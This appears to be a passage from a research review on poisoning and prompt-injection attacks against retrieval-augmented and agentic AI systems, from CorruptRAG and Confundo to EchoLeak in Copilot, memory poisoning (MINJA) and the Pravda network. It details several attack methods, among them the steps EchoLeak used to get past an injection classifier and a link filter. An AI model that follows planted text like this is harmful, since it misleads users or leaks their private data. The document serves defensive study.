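The experiment has a serious limitation. If 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, the model typically received five false passages and no true one. It had no conflicting passages to weigh, and a model that answers faithfully from its documents would fail this test. Korn (2026) makes the same objection in *Architecture Matters*.

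The attacker also knew the exact wording of the question. Some questions inside a company are easy to guess. For example, a supplier can expect the accounts department to ask for the supplier's bank details, and can send a document that gives new ones. But the supplier cannot know whether someone will type "What is Acme's account number?" or "Where do we pay Acme?"

### One passage against honest ones

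*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one poisoned text per question. Stating a false answer may not be enough to mislead the model when it also retrieves accurate passages, so the text mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information.

The simplest version joins the question and the two answers in a fixed template. It works poorly when somebody asks a different question about the same fact, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose. On Natural Questions, they reported success rates of 97% for the template and 95% for the prose.

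Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, compared several attacks under the same limit of one document per question. Their own attack invents a reason for the change, such as newly discovered records, and adds a list of institutions that supposedly accept it. AuthChain, an earlier attack, relies on a chain of invented evidence and an authoritative source. The table gives the range of success rates across four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights:

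| Attack | Natural Questions (115–127 honest passages) | HotpotQA (200) | MS-MARCO (9,139) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, prose version | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG's success rate falls by more than half when it inserts one poisoned text instead of five, although the one-text test also used smaller models and document stores, which may account for some of the drop.

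The stores in this test were tiny because Lu and colleagues kept only the honest passages relevant to their sample of questions. They then added 100 poisoned documents, one for each question. Nearly half the documents in the Natural Questions store were poisoned. Poisoned documents were a small minority only in the MS-MARCO store, at about 1%, and the newer attacks had similar success rates there.

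The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain. Each figure comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. In a later test with apparently the same settings, their attack succeeded on 71% of Natural Questions items, compared with 88% in the main test. That difference is larger than their attack's lead over any of the newer attacks.

The MS-MARCO results separate the two conditions quite clearly. With PoisonedRAG, at least one planted document was retrieved for 88% of questions, but the model with the middling result gave the false answer to only 37%. With ToxicRAG, planted documents were retrieved for only 66% of questions, but the same model gave the false answer to 62%. ToxicRAG's more elaborate story was harder to retrieve, but when it was retrieved, the model nearly always gave the false answer.

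### Reworded questions and split passages

Hu and colleagues argue that most earlier tests were too easy for the attacker because they used short texts that fitted into one chunk and questions worded exactly as the attacker had anticipated. In a real store, the planted text sits somewhere in a longer document, and a chunk boundary may cut through it. One chunk might then hold the question and the other the false answer, so that the system retrieves the first chunk, which contains nothing false.

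The risk depends on length. If a text of $L$ tokens lands at a random position, and the system cuts documents into chunks of $C$ tokens without overlap, the chance of a cut is

$$\Pr[\text{split}]=\frac{L-1}{C}\qquad\text{for } L\le C.$$

A 40-token text has a 30% chance of being split across two chunks when chunks have 128 tokens. AuthChain's texts average about 115 words, probably around 150 tokens, so they can't fit into one chunk.

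Hu and colleagues developed Confundo, an attack that uses a small language model trained to write poisoned text. Training rewards the model when several retrievers rank its text highly and when another model, given the text, produces the attacker's answer. It also tests the text on rewordings of the question and cuts it at random points, rewarding whichever piece works better. The model learns to write short texts in which either half works on its own. A further reward for fluent language makes the texts harder to detect.

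In the main test, the system retrieved three chunks of 128 tokens each and used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer questions about Harry Potter. With one planted text per question, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the next best attack. When the researchers reworded the questions, Confundo's success rate fell by 7%, while the older attacks' rates fell by 40–50%. Removing the part of the training that prepares the texts for real document pipelines cut Confundo's success rate from 88% to 59%.

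This attacker still has to know roughly what people will ask, but no longer needs the exact words. A poison-writing model also did fairly well on target questions it had not trained on. For questions about news articles, the rate fell from 83% to 74%.

The 88% figure slightly overstates how well the attack works. Hu and colleagues describe the target system as unknown to the attacker, but its retriever was one of the three used to train the poison-writing model. In their tests, retrievers outside that group also selected the planted text almost every time, so the overlap probably matters little for retrieval. The success rate stayed between 86% and 92% when the target system used other language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

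The attack also works on the opinions a system expresses. The researchers asked about controversial subjects and used a classifier to count negative answers. Poisoning raised the share of negative answers from 6% to 60% in one system. Two earlier attacks designed for this purpose raised it to 10% at most.

In another test, Hu and colleagues hid text in the code of a web page about an invented academic, where a visitor would not see it. A system that had indexed the page could then answer only 2 of 40 questions it had previously answered correctly. They suggest that site owners could use this method to stop others from using their pages without permission. The same method could work in a private store if the software that extracts text from a CV or a supplier's file also keeps text that people can't see.

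### The same poison in four systems

The studies above mostly used systems that retrieve once and answer once. Korn tested whether other designs resist better. He planted one document per question in a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and ran 921 questions through four systems, all built on the same language model, GPT-5-mini:

- The basic system retrieves ten passages and answers from them in one step.
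- The agentic system can search again with different words and open individual documents before it answers.
- The debate system gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the answer.
- The recursive system receives whole articles on the subject, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes small programs to search and compare them, and calls the model again on selected parts.

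Korn used two kinds of poison. One was an ordinary passage with a false answer, much like an outdated or mistaken document. The other was the prose version of CorruptRAG. The success rates below cover only questions that each system answered correctly without poison:

| System | Correct without poison | Fooled by an ordinary false passage | Fooled by CorruptRAG | Median time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
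| Basic | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% | 6.4 seconds |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% | 11.0 seconds |
| Debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% | Slowest overall |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 seconds |

A few extra seconds of searching cut CorruptRAG's success rate almost in half, but the agentic system still gave the false answer to more than four in ten questions it could otherwise answer.

CorruptRAG does better than an ordinary false passage partly because the question at its start gets it retrieved nearly every time. The ordinary passage reached the model for about 61.5% of questions, except in the recursive system, where it did so for 94.5%. To separate the effect of retrieval from that of wording, Korn compared the two attacks on questions for which the system had retrieved both texts. In the basic system, CorruptRAG's advantage was 50.2 percentage points, of which 32.2 came from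 the wording and 18.0 from better retrieval. In the agentic system, the wording accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points.

The attack therefore works mainly by claiming that other sources are outdated. The agentic system searched for more evidence but could still repeat the attacker's reason for ignoring it. Of its false answers, 63% repeated phrases typical of the attack, such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34% for the basic system.

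In the debate system, CorruptRAG's wording gave it no measurable advantage over an ordinary false passage. But this version of the system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without poison, and Korn notes that his implementation differs from the original, so the result is weak evidence of what debate could achieve. The recursive system's rate may be low because the model reasons better when it uses a program to compare passages, or because the planted text has less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten.

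Conditions in a private store may be worse than in this test. Korn chose questions for which a correct passage was among the ten retrieved, and GPT-5-mini had probably learned many of the answers in pretraining. More searching helps only if the store contains correct information, and a company's store may hold only one document on a supplier's payment terms. The model also cannot have learned those terms from the web.

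### An email that could make Copilot send data out

The attacks described so far produce false answers, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would have let an outsider steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs discovered the flaw. One of them, Ravia (2025), calls the underlying problem an "LLM Scope Violation" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Text from outside the company could make the model use data that only insiders should be able to see.

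The attack was an indirect prompt injection, and it had to get past several defences in a row. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct them in *EchoLeak* (2025):

1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. Microsoft runs a classifier that looks for injected instructions, but the email was worded as if it addressed the human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot retrieved part of the email along with internal material. A long email that covered many likely subjects had a better chance of being among the retrieved chunks.
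3. The instructions told the model to take sensitive information from the material in front of it and put it into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links, but it overlooked a less common way of writing them.
4. The address belonged to an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it at once and sent the information along with the request. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but the attacker could route the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

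Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. However, the email had no effect until someone asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, which might include emails, files and chat messages. Copilot's permission checks did not prevent this because the employee was allowed to see the material. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, organisations were vulnerable under the default settings.

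Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw there. Customers did not have to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

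Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), also lists exploitation as "none". It dates from 14 June, three days after publication. Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's records, so the evidence that no one used the attack comes mainly from Microsoft.

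Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from a production AI system, but the theft took place only in the researchers' demonstration. Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed these attacks closely, also counts a dozen earlier products with similar flaws. In those products, data leaked through a link that the user clicked, and EchoLeak was new in requiring no click.

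Willison attributes all these flaws to a combination of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used. But an attacker who plants a false answer about a supplier's bank details doesn't need to send data out, so closing such routes doesn't stop PoisonedRAG and its successors.

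### A colleague's document

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also studied attacks on Copilot, this time by an insider. The attacker is an employee who can save documents in a shared folder but has no special privileges. The employee writes a document with false figures, for example about sales, and adds a sentence telling the model to prioritize it over other documents. Copilot then answered colleagues' questions with the false figures, even though the correct document was still in the store.

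This combines a false claim with an injected instruction. A filter might catch the instruction, but CorruptRAG achieves something similar by stating that the other documents are out of date. Many legitimate documents contain similar statements about the documents they replace.

The researchers also found that Copilot could answer from a cached copy of a document for a while after someone deleted the original. A company that removes a poisoned file therefore needs to check that it is also gone from the index and any caches.

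### Notes that outlast the session

Assistant memory makes poisoning harder to remove. If a retrieved email or web page influences the notes an assistant saves for later sessions, the attacker's text keeps affecting the assistant after the email or page is gone.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a planted email has a 5% chance of being retrieved with each question, and that the user deletes it after 20 questions. Without memory, the email affects about one answer. If the assistant saves a note the first time it retrieves the email, the chance that a note exists by the time of deletion is

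$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

That note can then affect every later conversation in which the assistant reads it. Some assistants include all their saved notes in every conversation, so the attacker has to satisfy the retrieval condition only once. Others search their notes as they would search documents, so a note affects only the answers to questions similar to it.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to send later conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked that route for sending data out of its macOS app, but the fix did not stop web pages from planting instructions in memory.

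An attacker can affect other people's conversations when an agent keeps one memory for all its users. In MINJA, an attack described by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the replies. The agents in their experiments stored a record of each completed task, including the agent's reasoning, and retrieved similar records as examples for new tasks.

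The attacker cannot write to this memory directly, so they have to make the agent produce the harmful record. In one experiment, the agent answered questions about patients' medical records. The attacker asked about one patient and added a remark that led the agent to reason that this patient's data was now stored under another patient's number. The agent saved this reasoning with the query. The attacker then repeated the query several times, shortening the remark each time. The agent followed the pattern of its earlier records and eventually reasoned the same way without any remark, which produced a record that paired a normal-looking question with false reasoning.

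When another user later asked about the same patient, the agent retrieved these records and looked up the wrong person's data. The attack usually succeeded, both in planting the records and in changing the agent's later behaviour. Shortening the remark makes a record more likely to be retrieved, because a record with a plain question in it is more similar to what the next user asks.

MINJA depends on a shared memory and on an agent that saves its work without an independent check. A personal assistant that keeps each user's notes separate would not pass a planted record on to anyone else. The attack is probably also less likely to work if the memory already holds many correct records about the same patient, because these compete with the planted ones for the few places in the model's input, as legitimate passages do in a document store.

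Cleaning up such a memory is difficult because false records can multiply. An agent that follows a planted example saves its own result as another record, from an innocent user's session. Deleting everything the attacker's account created would leave those records in place. To find them, the operator needs to know which earlier records the agent retrieved when it wrote each new one.

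## Tests of research agents that read forums and wikis

A deep-research agent reads the live web instead of a private store, and its searches differ from run to run even when the question stays the same. Planting a comment on one page therefore seems unlikely to work unless those searches keep returning the same pages.

### The same few pages

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the restaurant experiment, first measured how often that happens. They took 16 basic questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract or which antivirus program is best, and had a language model reword each ten times. They put the resulting 176 questions to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and logged every address the agents retrieved.

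Eight user-generated platforms supplied 16.7% of the URLs for Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of these pages were on Reddit. These shares are probably a little low because the count omits smaller forums, including Xfinity's customer forum, which some of the published example reports cite. But the researchers chose topics where they expected community advice to matter and manipulation to be worthwhile, so the shares don't represent web searches in general.

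Zhang and colleagues measure how consistently a page comes up for related questions by its recurrence:

$$\rho_A(u;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[u\in R_A(q)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the page, $Q$ is a set of related questions, and $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages that agent $A$ retrieves for question $q$. The bracketed term is 1 if the page is in that set and 0 otherwise. If the agent retrieves a Reddit thread for 8 of a topic's 11 questions, the thread's recurrence is $8/11\approx 0.73$. If later searches returned the same pages, a comment on that thread would be on a page the agent retrieves for 73% of the questions.

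OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. STORM, which searches most widely, retrieved 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions in the same topic, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. Of STORM's 163 pages, 48 came up for questions about cancelling Xfinity and one for questions about weight-loss supplements.

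Of the 181 pages that recurred for STORM or Co-STORM, 37 recurred for both, so a single comment on one of those 37 could reach users of both agents.

An attacker may not be able to use a page even if it recurs often. These agents read only the text that accompanies a YouTube video, such as its title, description and any available comments. A stranger can add a comment but can't change the rest.

### Adding text on the way to the agent

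To carry out the attack, the researchers used GeoStorm, their software for altering search results before they reached the agent. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in the unaltered runs. GeoStorm then added the planted text whenever that page appeared again.

A language model produced the text by writing a paragraph that promoted an invented product or service, rewriting it to make a citation more likely, and then cutting it to about 13 words. The rewriting prompt included 80% of the topic's questions, but a 13-word sentence can't keep much of their wording.

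This setup helps the attacker in two ways. The researchers chose the target from the agent's earlier searches. An outsider could see those searches for an open agent but not for a commercial one. GeoStorm also put the planted sentence into the snippet every time the page came up. A real search engine selects which part of a page to show and may well leave out one comment in a long thread.

### One altered page

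These are the results for one altered page per topic:

| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the agent received the planted text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation: the report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention: the report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, counting only exposed runs | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

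The third row is the product of the first and the fourth. For STORM, $0.762\times 0.486\approx 0.37$.

According to the study's abstract, agents cited the attacker's content in 38–51% of reports. In the tables, that range is the mention rate among exposed runs, those in which the agent retrieved the content. The rate across all runs was 22–37%. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026), which covers an earlier version of the study, correctly describes the 38–51% as mentions after retrieval.

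Even the 22–37% is probably somewhat high as an average over the 11 topics. STORM's percentages match 109 exposures and 53 mentions in 143 runs, which is the number of questions outside the two supplement topics, where STORM had no exposures. Over all 176 questions, 53 mentions would be 30% rather than 37%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to this attack is getting the agent to receive the altered page. This holds for Co-STORM's citations, since it cited the page whenever it received it. But Co-STORM was more likely to leave out the product after receiving the planted text (49% of the time) than to not receive the text at all (39% of runs).

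Altering the three most frequent pages in each topic raised the overall mention rate to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Altering every page in a subreddit or similar section of a site worked best against STORM, raising the rate to 51.4%. With OmniThink, this strategy raised exposure to 86.4%, but the agent named the product in only 20.0% of runs, slightly fewer than when a single page was altered.

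### Why agents and topics differ

Co-STORM accepts every snippet without checking its content. Simulated experts take turns discussing the question, and anything an expert cites enters a knowledge base that the agent uses to write its report. Zhang and colleagues describe Co-STORM's perfect citation score in terms of text entering this knowledge base, so the score may overstate how often a reader would see the citation.

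STORM researches each question from three perspectives, and some of its simulated researchers ignore the planted text. OmniThink cuts its material into chunks and gives the model only the three chunks most similar in meaning to each section of the report. This step removes some of the planted text, although it wasn't designed as a defence.

Results varied even more by topic than by agent. Among exposed runs, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 66.7% of Co-STORM's reports, 100% of STORM's and 45.0% of OmniThink's. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in 30.0%, 0% and 22.2%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suspect that one more towing company fits easily into a discussion of alternatives to a big motoring club, whereas models are less likely to include an unknown coin. The vacuum-cleaner question was also hard to exploit, with rates of 14.3% for Co-STORM and 18.2% for STORM.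 The question was which of two named products is better, so a third has little place in the answer.

The ranking of topics is only rough, because most topics had only 11 questions and the rates within a topic can vary widely. In a separate test of text length, the researchers repeated the one-page attack on the Xfinity topic, again with about 13 words. Co-STORM named the invented service in 72.2% of exposed runs, up from 41.2% in the main test. STORM's rate rose from 43.5% to 66.7%, while OmniThink's fell from 61.5% to 50.0%. New wording or chance could explain these differences.

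In the length test, Co-STORM still cited the page every time when the text was eight words long, but it named the service in only 15.4% of exposed runs. Text that short can get a page into the notes, but it gives the model little to say about the product. With 21 words, Co-STORM always named the service.

### Whole threads instead of snippets

By default, these agents see only snippets of Reddit threads because Reddit blocks their simple page requests. A commercial agent with its own crawler may read the whole thread. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by fetching full threads from an archive and adding about 130 words to the end of each. They altered three pages per topic.

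The planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented product appeared in 52.5% of exposed runs for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the one-page snippet test and find little change for Co-STORM and a modest drop for the others. The snippet test with three altered pages is a fairer comparison, and its rates were 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%. The rates were therefore 9 to 12 percentage points lower when the agents read whole threads, even though the planted text was ten times as long.

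The loss is surprisingly small, given how little of the material was planted. None of the three agents filters out doubtful passages within a page, and planted text stays in Co-STORM's notes if it is cited in just one turn. Across all runs, the mention rate was 18–31%. This rate is probably the better guide to how a real comment could affect these agents, because it doesn't depend on the search engine choosing the comment for its snippet.

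### A supplement that does not exist

After the first version of the study appeared, Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers were spamming a subreddit for biohackers. Zhang and colleagues then added a test based on Reddit posts from people deciding whether to take compounds with little evidence behind them, such as experimental peptides. They used a language model to turn the posts into 460 questions for Co-STORM.

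The planted snippet was a short personal story about switching from the compound in the question to a better, invented one. Co-STORM received the text in 99 runs (21.5%) and named the invented compound in 46 reports (10%). When it received the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The attack was less successful overall because the questions covered dozens of compounds, and the altered pages came up less often.

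The study describes these 46 reports as recommending the compound, but it counted any report in which the name appeared. In the published example, the report says that some dissatisfied users had switched to the invented compound and had better results. This is weaker than advice to take it, but may still be persuasive, because the agent presented one person's story as the experience of several users and attached it to a genuine-looking statistic about people for whom the original drug hadn't worked.

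### What commercial agents cite

Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research. The citations in the finished reports differed greatly:

| Agent | Citations in 176 reports | To user-generated pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 5,157 | 623 (12.1%) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 748 | 3 (0.4%) |

Gemini also cited 102 user-generated pages for more than one question in a topic. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 of the 33 questions on that subject. An attacker could therefore target these pages, but nobody tested whether Gemini would repeat a claim planted in them.

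OpenAI's 0.4% is harder to interpret. Its agent might avoid forums when searching, or it might read them and cite something else. It cited only about four addresses per report, compared with 29 for Gemini, so its reports are weak evidence of what it read.

Ordinary AI search shows a similar contrast. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to small models from OpenAI and Google every day for 90 days, with web search on. Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations. ChatGPT cited far fewer pages, and 64% of its citations went to the internet providers' own websites.

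### Writing for AI search

Generative engine optimization (GEO), named by analogy with search engine optimization, is the practice of writing or changing content so that AI systems cite it. Companies have a strong incentive to try it, because people who read an AI answer rarely click on its sources, so a company needs to be in the answer for them to hear of it. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis that found that only 1% of Google users who see an AI summary click on one of its sources, while 15% click on an ordinary result when there is no summary.

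Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimization (GEO) as a research subject in 2024. They found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an answer. Later researchers automated the optimization. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), Wu, Zhong and colleagues prompted language models to explain which sources they prefer, extracted rules from the explanations and rewrote pages to follow them.

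GEO techniques work on both accurate and false content. A hotel that uses them to make an accurate page about itself easier to quote is not poisoning anything, but Zhang and colleagues used a GEO prompt to prepare their planted texts. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which presents another rewriting method, acknowledges that people could misuse such methods by fabricating citations or adding unsupported claims. Its own prompts forbid this, but anyone else can write a prompt without that rule.

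Much of this research gives a model a fixed set of sources and measures which ones it uses. On the live web, a page must first appear in the search results. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website so that a popular site's advantage didn't distort the result. Pages whose title and paragraphs matched people's questions received more citations. Several practices that consultants recommend made no clear difference. For example, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations in comparisons across websites, but 3.4% fewer in comparisons within a website. This decrease is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

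The measured page properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of a website, while whether and where the pages came up in ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. This suggests why commenting on an existing thread is attractive to an attacker. The thread is already in the search results, so the attacker doesn't have to get a new page into them, which is the hardest part of GEO.

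An agent may not keep returning to the same thread, however. Within a website, the differences in how often ChatGPT cited each page were 40% the same from one two-week period to the next, but only 14% the same ten weeks later. For Gemini, the figures were 47% and 29%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often their target pages recurred over time. An attacker who wants a lasting effect would probably need to keep finding new threads.

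### Newer models

All three agents in the poisoning tests ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Other researchers have since tested stronger models, though with different attacks. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) collected real search results, mostly in Chinese, for 225 products and replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one. Each of 12 models then read ten pages and made recommendations. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) placed fabricated pages in the search results of 13 models that could run further searches. It counted an attack as successful if the answer endorsed the attacker's product or service.

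Rates ranged from 13.3% to 73.8% in the first study and from 0% to 31.4% in the second. Four models took part in both:

| Model | Luo and Chen: brand swapped in real pages | Chen and colleagues: fabricated pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 9.1% |

The best model in the first column is the worst in the second. The small difference between the measures can't explain this, because 99% of the invented brands that Luo and Chen counted were on the model's list of recommendations. The difference in planted material is a more likely reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noticed that the fabricated pages looked coordinated and relied on the remaining results. A genuine review with one name changed has no such signs of coordination. The studies also differed in language and subject,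 as the second used English questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

A forum comment is not quite like either attack, because it adds a claim to a real page and leaves the competitors' names in place. Luo and Chen tested something similar by inserting a promotional paragraph into otherwise unchanged pages, and on average this was the weakest of their three methods. Their paper's title also needs qualifying, because a single altered page worked on up to 27% of products, but only as the top result and only for the two most vulnerable of six open-weights models. In any lower position, it worked on an average of 1–4% of products across the six models. The top result was a user-generated page for 52% of their queries, so an attacker could often find a suitable thread.

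The first study also supports the idea that planted names succeed less often in markets that models already have information about. Invented restaurants and other dining options appeared 81.7% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for invented phones and computers. The researchers tested two models with reasoning on and off, and reasoning made the invented brand 18 and 9 percentage points more likely to appear.

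In the second study, the success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one fabricated source to 55% with two and 77% with three, when the sources agreed and appeared independent. Repeating the same source didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product in 2.3% of cases when invisible text on a page ordered it to, and in 18.2% when the invisible text presented false evidence instead.

Neither study settles whether a newer research agent would catch a single planted comment by checking other pages. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, gave ten agents up to ten rounds to search and open pages. The agents recommended invented brands less often than models that received all the material at once, but they were no better at recognising the false evidence. They recognised it less often when the planted pages included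 ratings, certificates and user feedback that seemed to support the claim.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested models on questions about an artificial internet, so they couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The models could search as often as they liked, and thousands of truthful articles were available. Even so, one false article at the top of the results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%.

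The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that agents that run follow-up searches and cross-check sources often dilute the influence of a single planted page. It also describes an attack that overcomes this by adding one attacker-controlled result to every search the agent runs. A forum thread that appears in many of the agent's searches might have a similar effect without any control over the search engine. Zhang and colleagues measured how often threads recurred across users' questions, but an attacker facing an agent that cross-checks would need to know how often a thread recurs in the follow-up searches for a single question.

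## Manipulation observed in deployed systems

People have been trying to manipulate AI systems in public use since at least 2016. A full account of each case would establish who wrote the text, whether the system took it in during training or while answering, and whether its answers changed as a result. Most reports establish one or two of these points and assume the rest.

### Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal

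Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Tay learned from its conversations, and there is little doubt that users caused this behaviour by organising to send it offensive text. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few documented real-world poisoning attacks.

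It is much less clear how much Tay had learned. The bot also had a function that repeated whatever a user told it to, and some of its worst posts came from this function, which needs no training. In its public apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not describe Tay's design in enough detail to separate the effects of learning from those of repetition.

The NIST taxonomy's other two cases involve classifiers, which sort things into categories and don't generate text. Spammers tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. A chatbot that learns from its users' votes is open to the same kind of attack. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described at least four large attempts on Gmail between November 2017 and early 2018, but Google didn't report how far any of them succeeded.

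The third case concerns VirusTotal, a site where anyone can upload a suspicious file for many companies' malware scanners to check. In 2020, somebody uploaded many variants of one ransomware program, made with a tool that rewrites code automatically. According to MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI, some of the variants could not even run, yet scanners still classified them as that ransomware. The uploader is unknown, and MITRE's account does not show that training on the files made any scanner worse.

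### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots is probably the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that began publishing in April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

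The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, sampled the network's sites and estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and one in English averaged 955 visitors a month. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* adds that the sites have no search function, scroll badly and contain obvious mistranslations. The nonprofit infers that the network publishes for machines, and calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

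That inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network spreads some of Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs it. Viginum found that the sites use search engine optimization, but operators who only wanted to rank well on Google would use it too. The operators may also want large numbers to show to whoever pays them.

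### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested four chatbots from Manchester and Bern. The results look contradictory:

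| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or tested | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Claims | 15 false claims from the network | 13: five from NewsGuard, three well-known ones, five found only in Pravda stories |
| Wording | A neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request designed to produce misinformation | A yes-or-no question that also asks for sources |
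| What counts as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Answers collected | 450 | 416 |
| False answers | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers with a link to the network | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The two audits disagree much less in the last row than in the row above it. Both found that chatbots link to the network in roughly a tenth of their answers. They differ mainly on how often a chatbot endorses the false claim, which depends heavily on how the question is worded and the answers are scored.

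Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed that the claim was true or tried to extract misinformation. Suppose that its neutral questions had produced false answers only 5% of the time. The other prompts would then have needed a rate of about 48% to give the same total, since

$$\frac{5\%+48\%+48\%}{3}\approx 33.7\%.$$

That is quite plausible for a chatbot that someone is deliberately leading. NewsGuard gives no separate rates for the three kinds of prompt in the text of its report, so nobody can check this directly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, later found the same tendency when it asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in 2025. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to manipulative ones.

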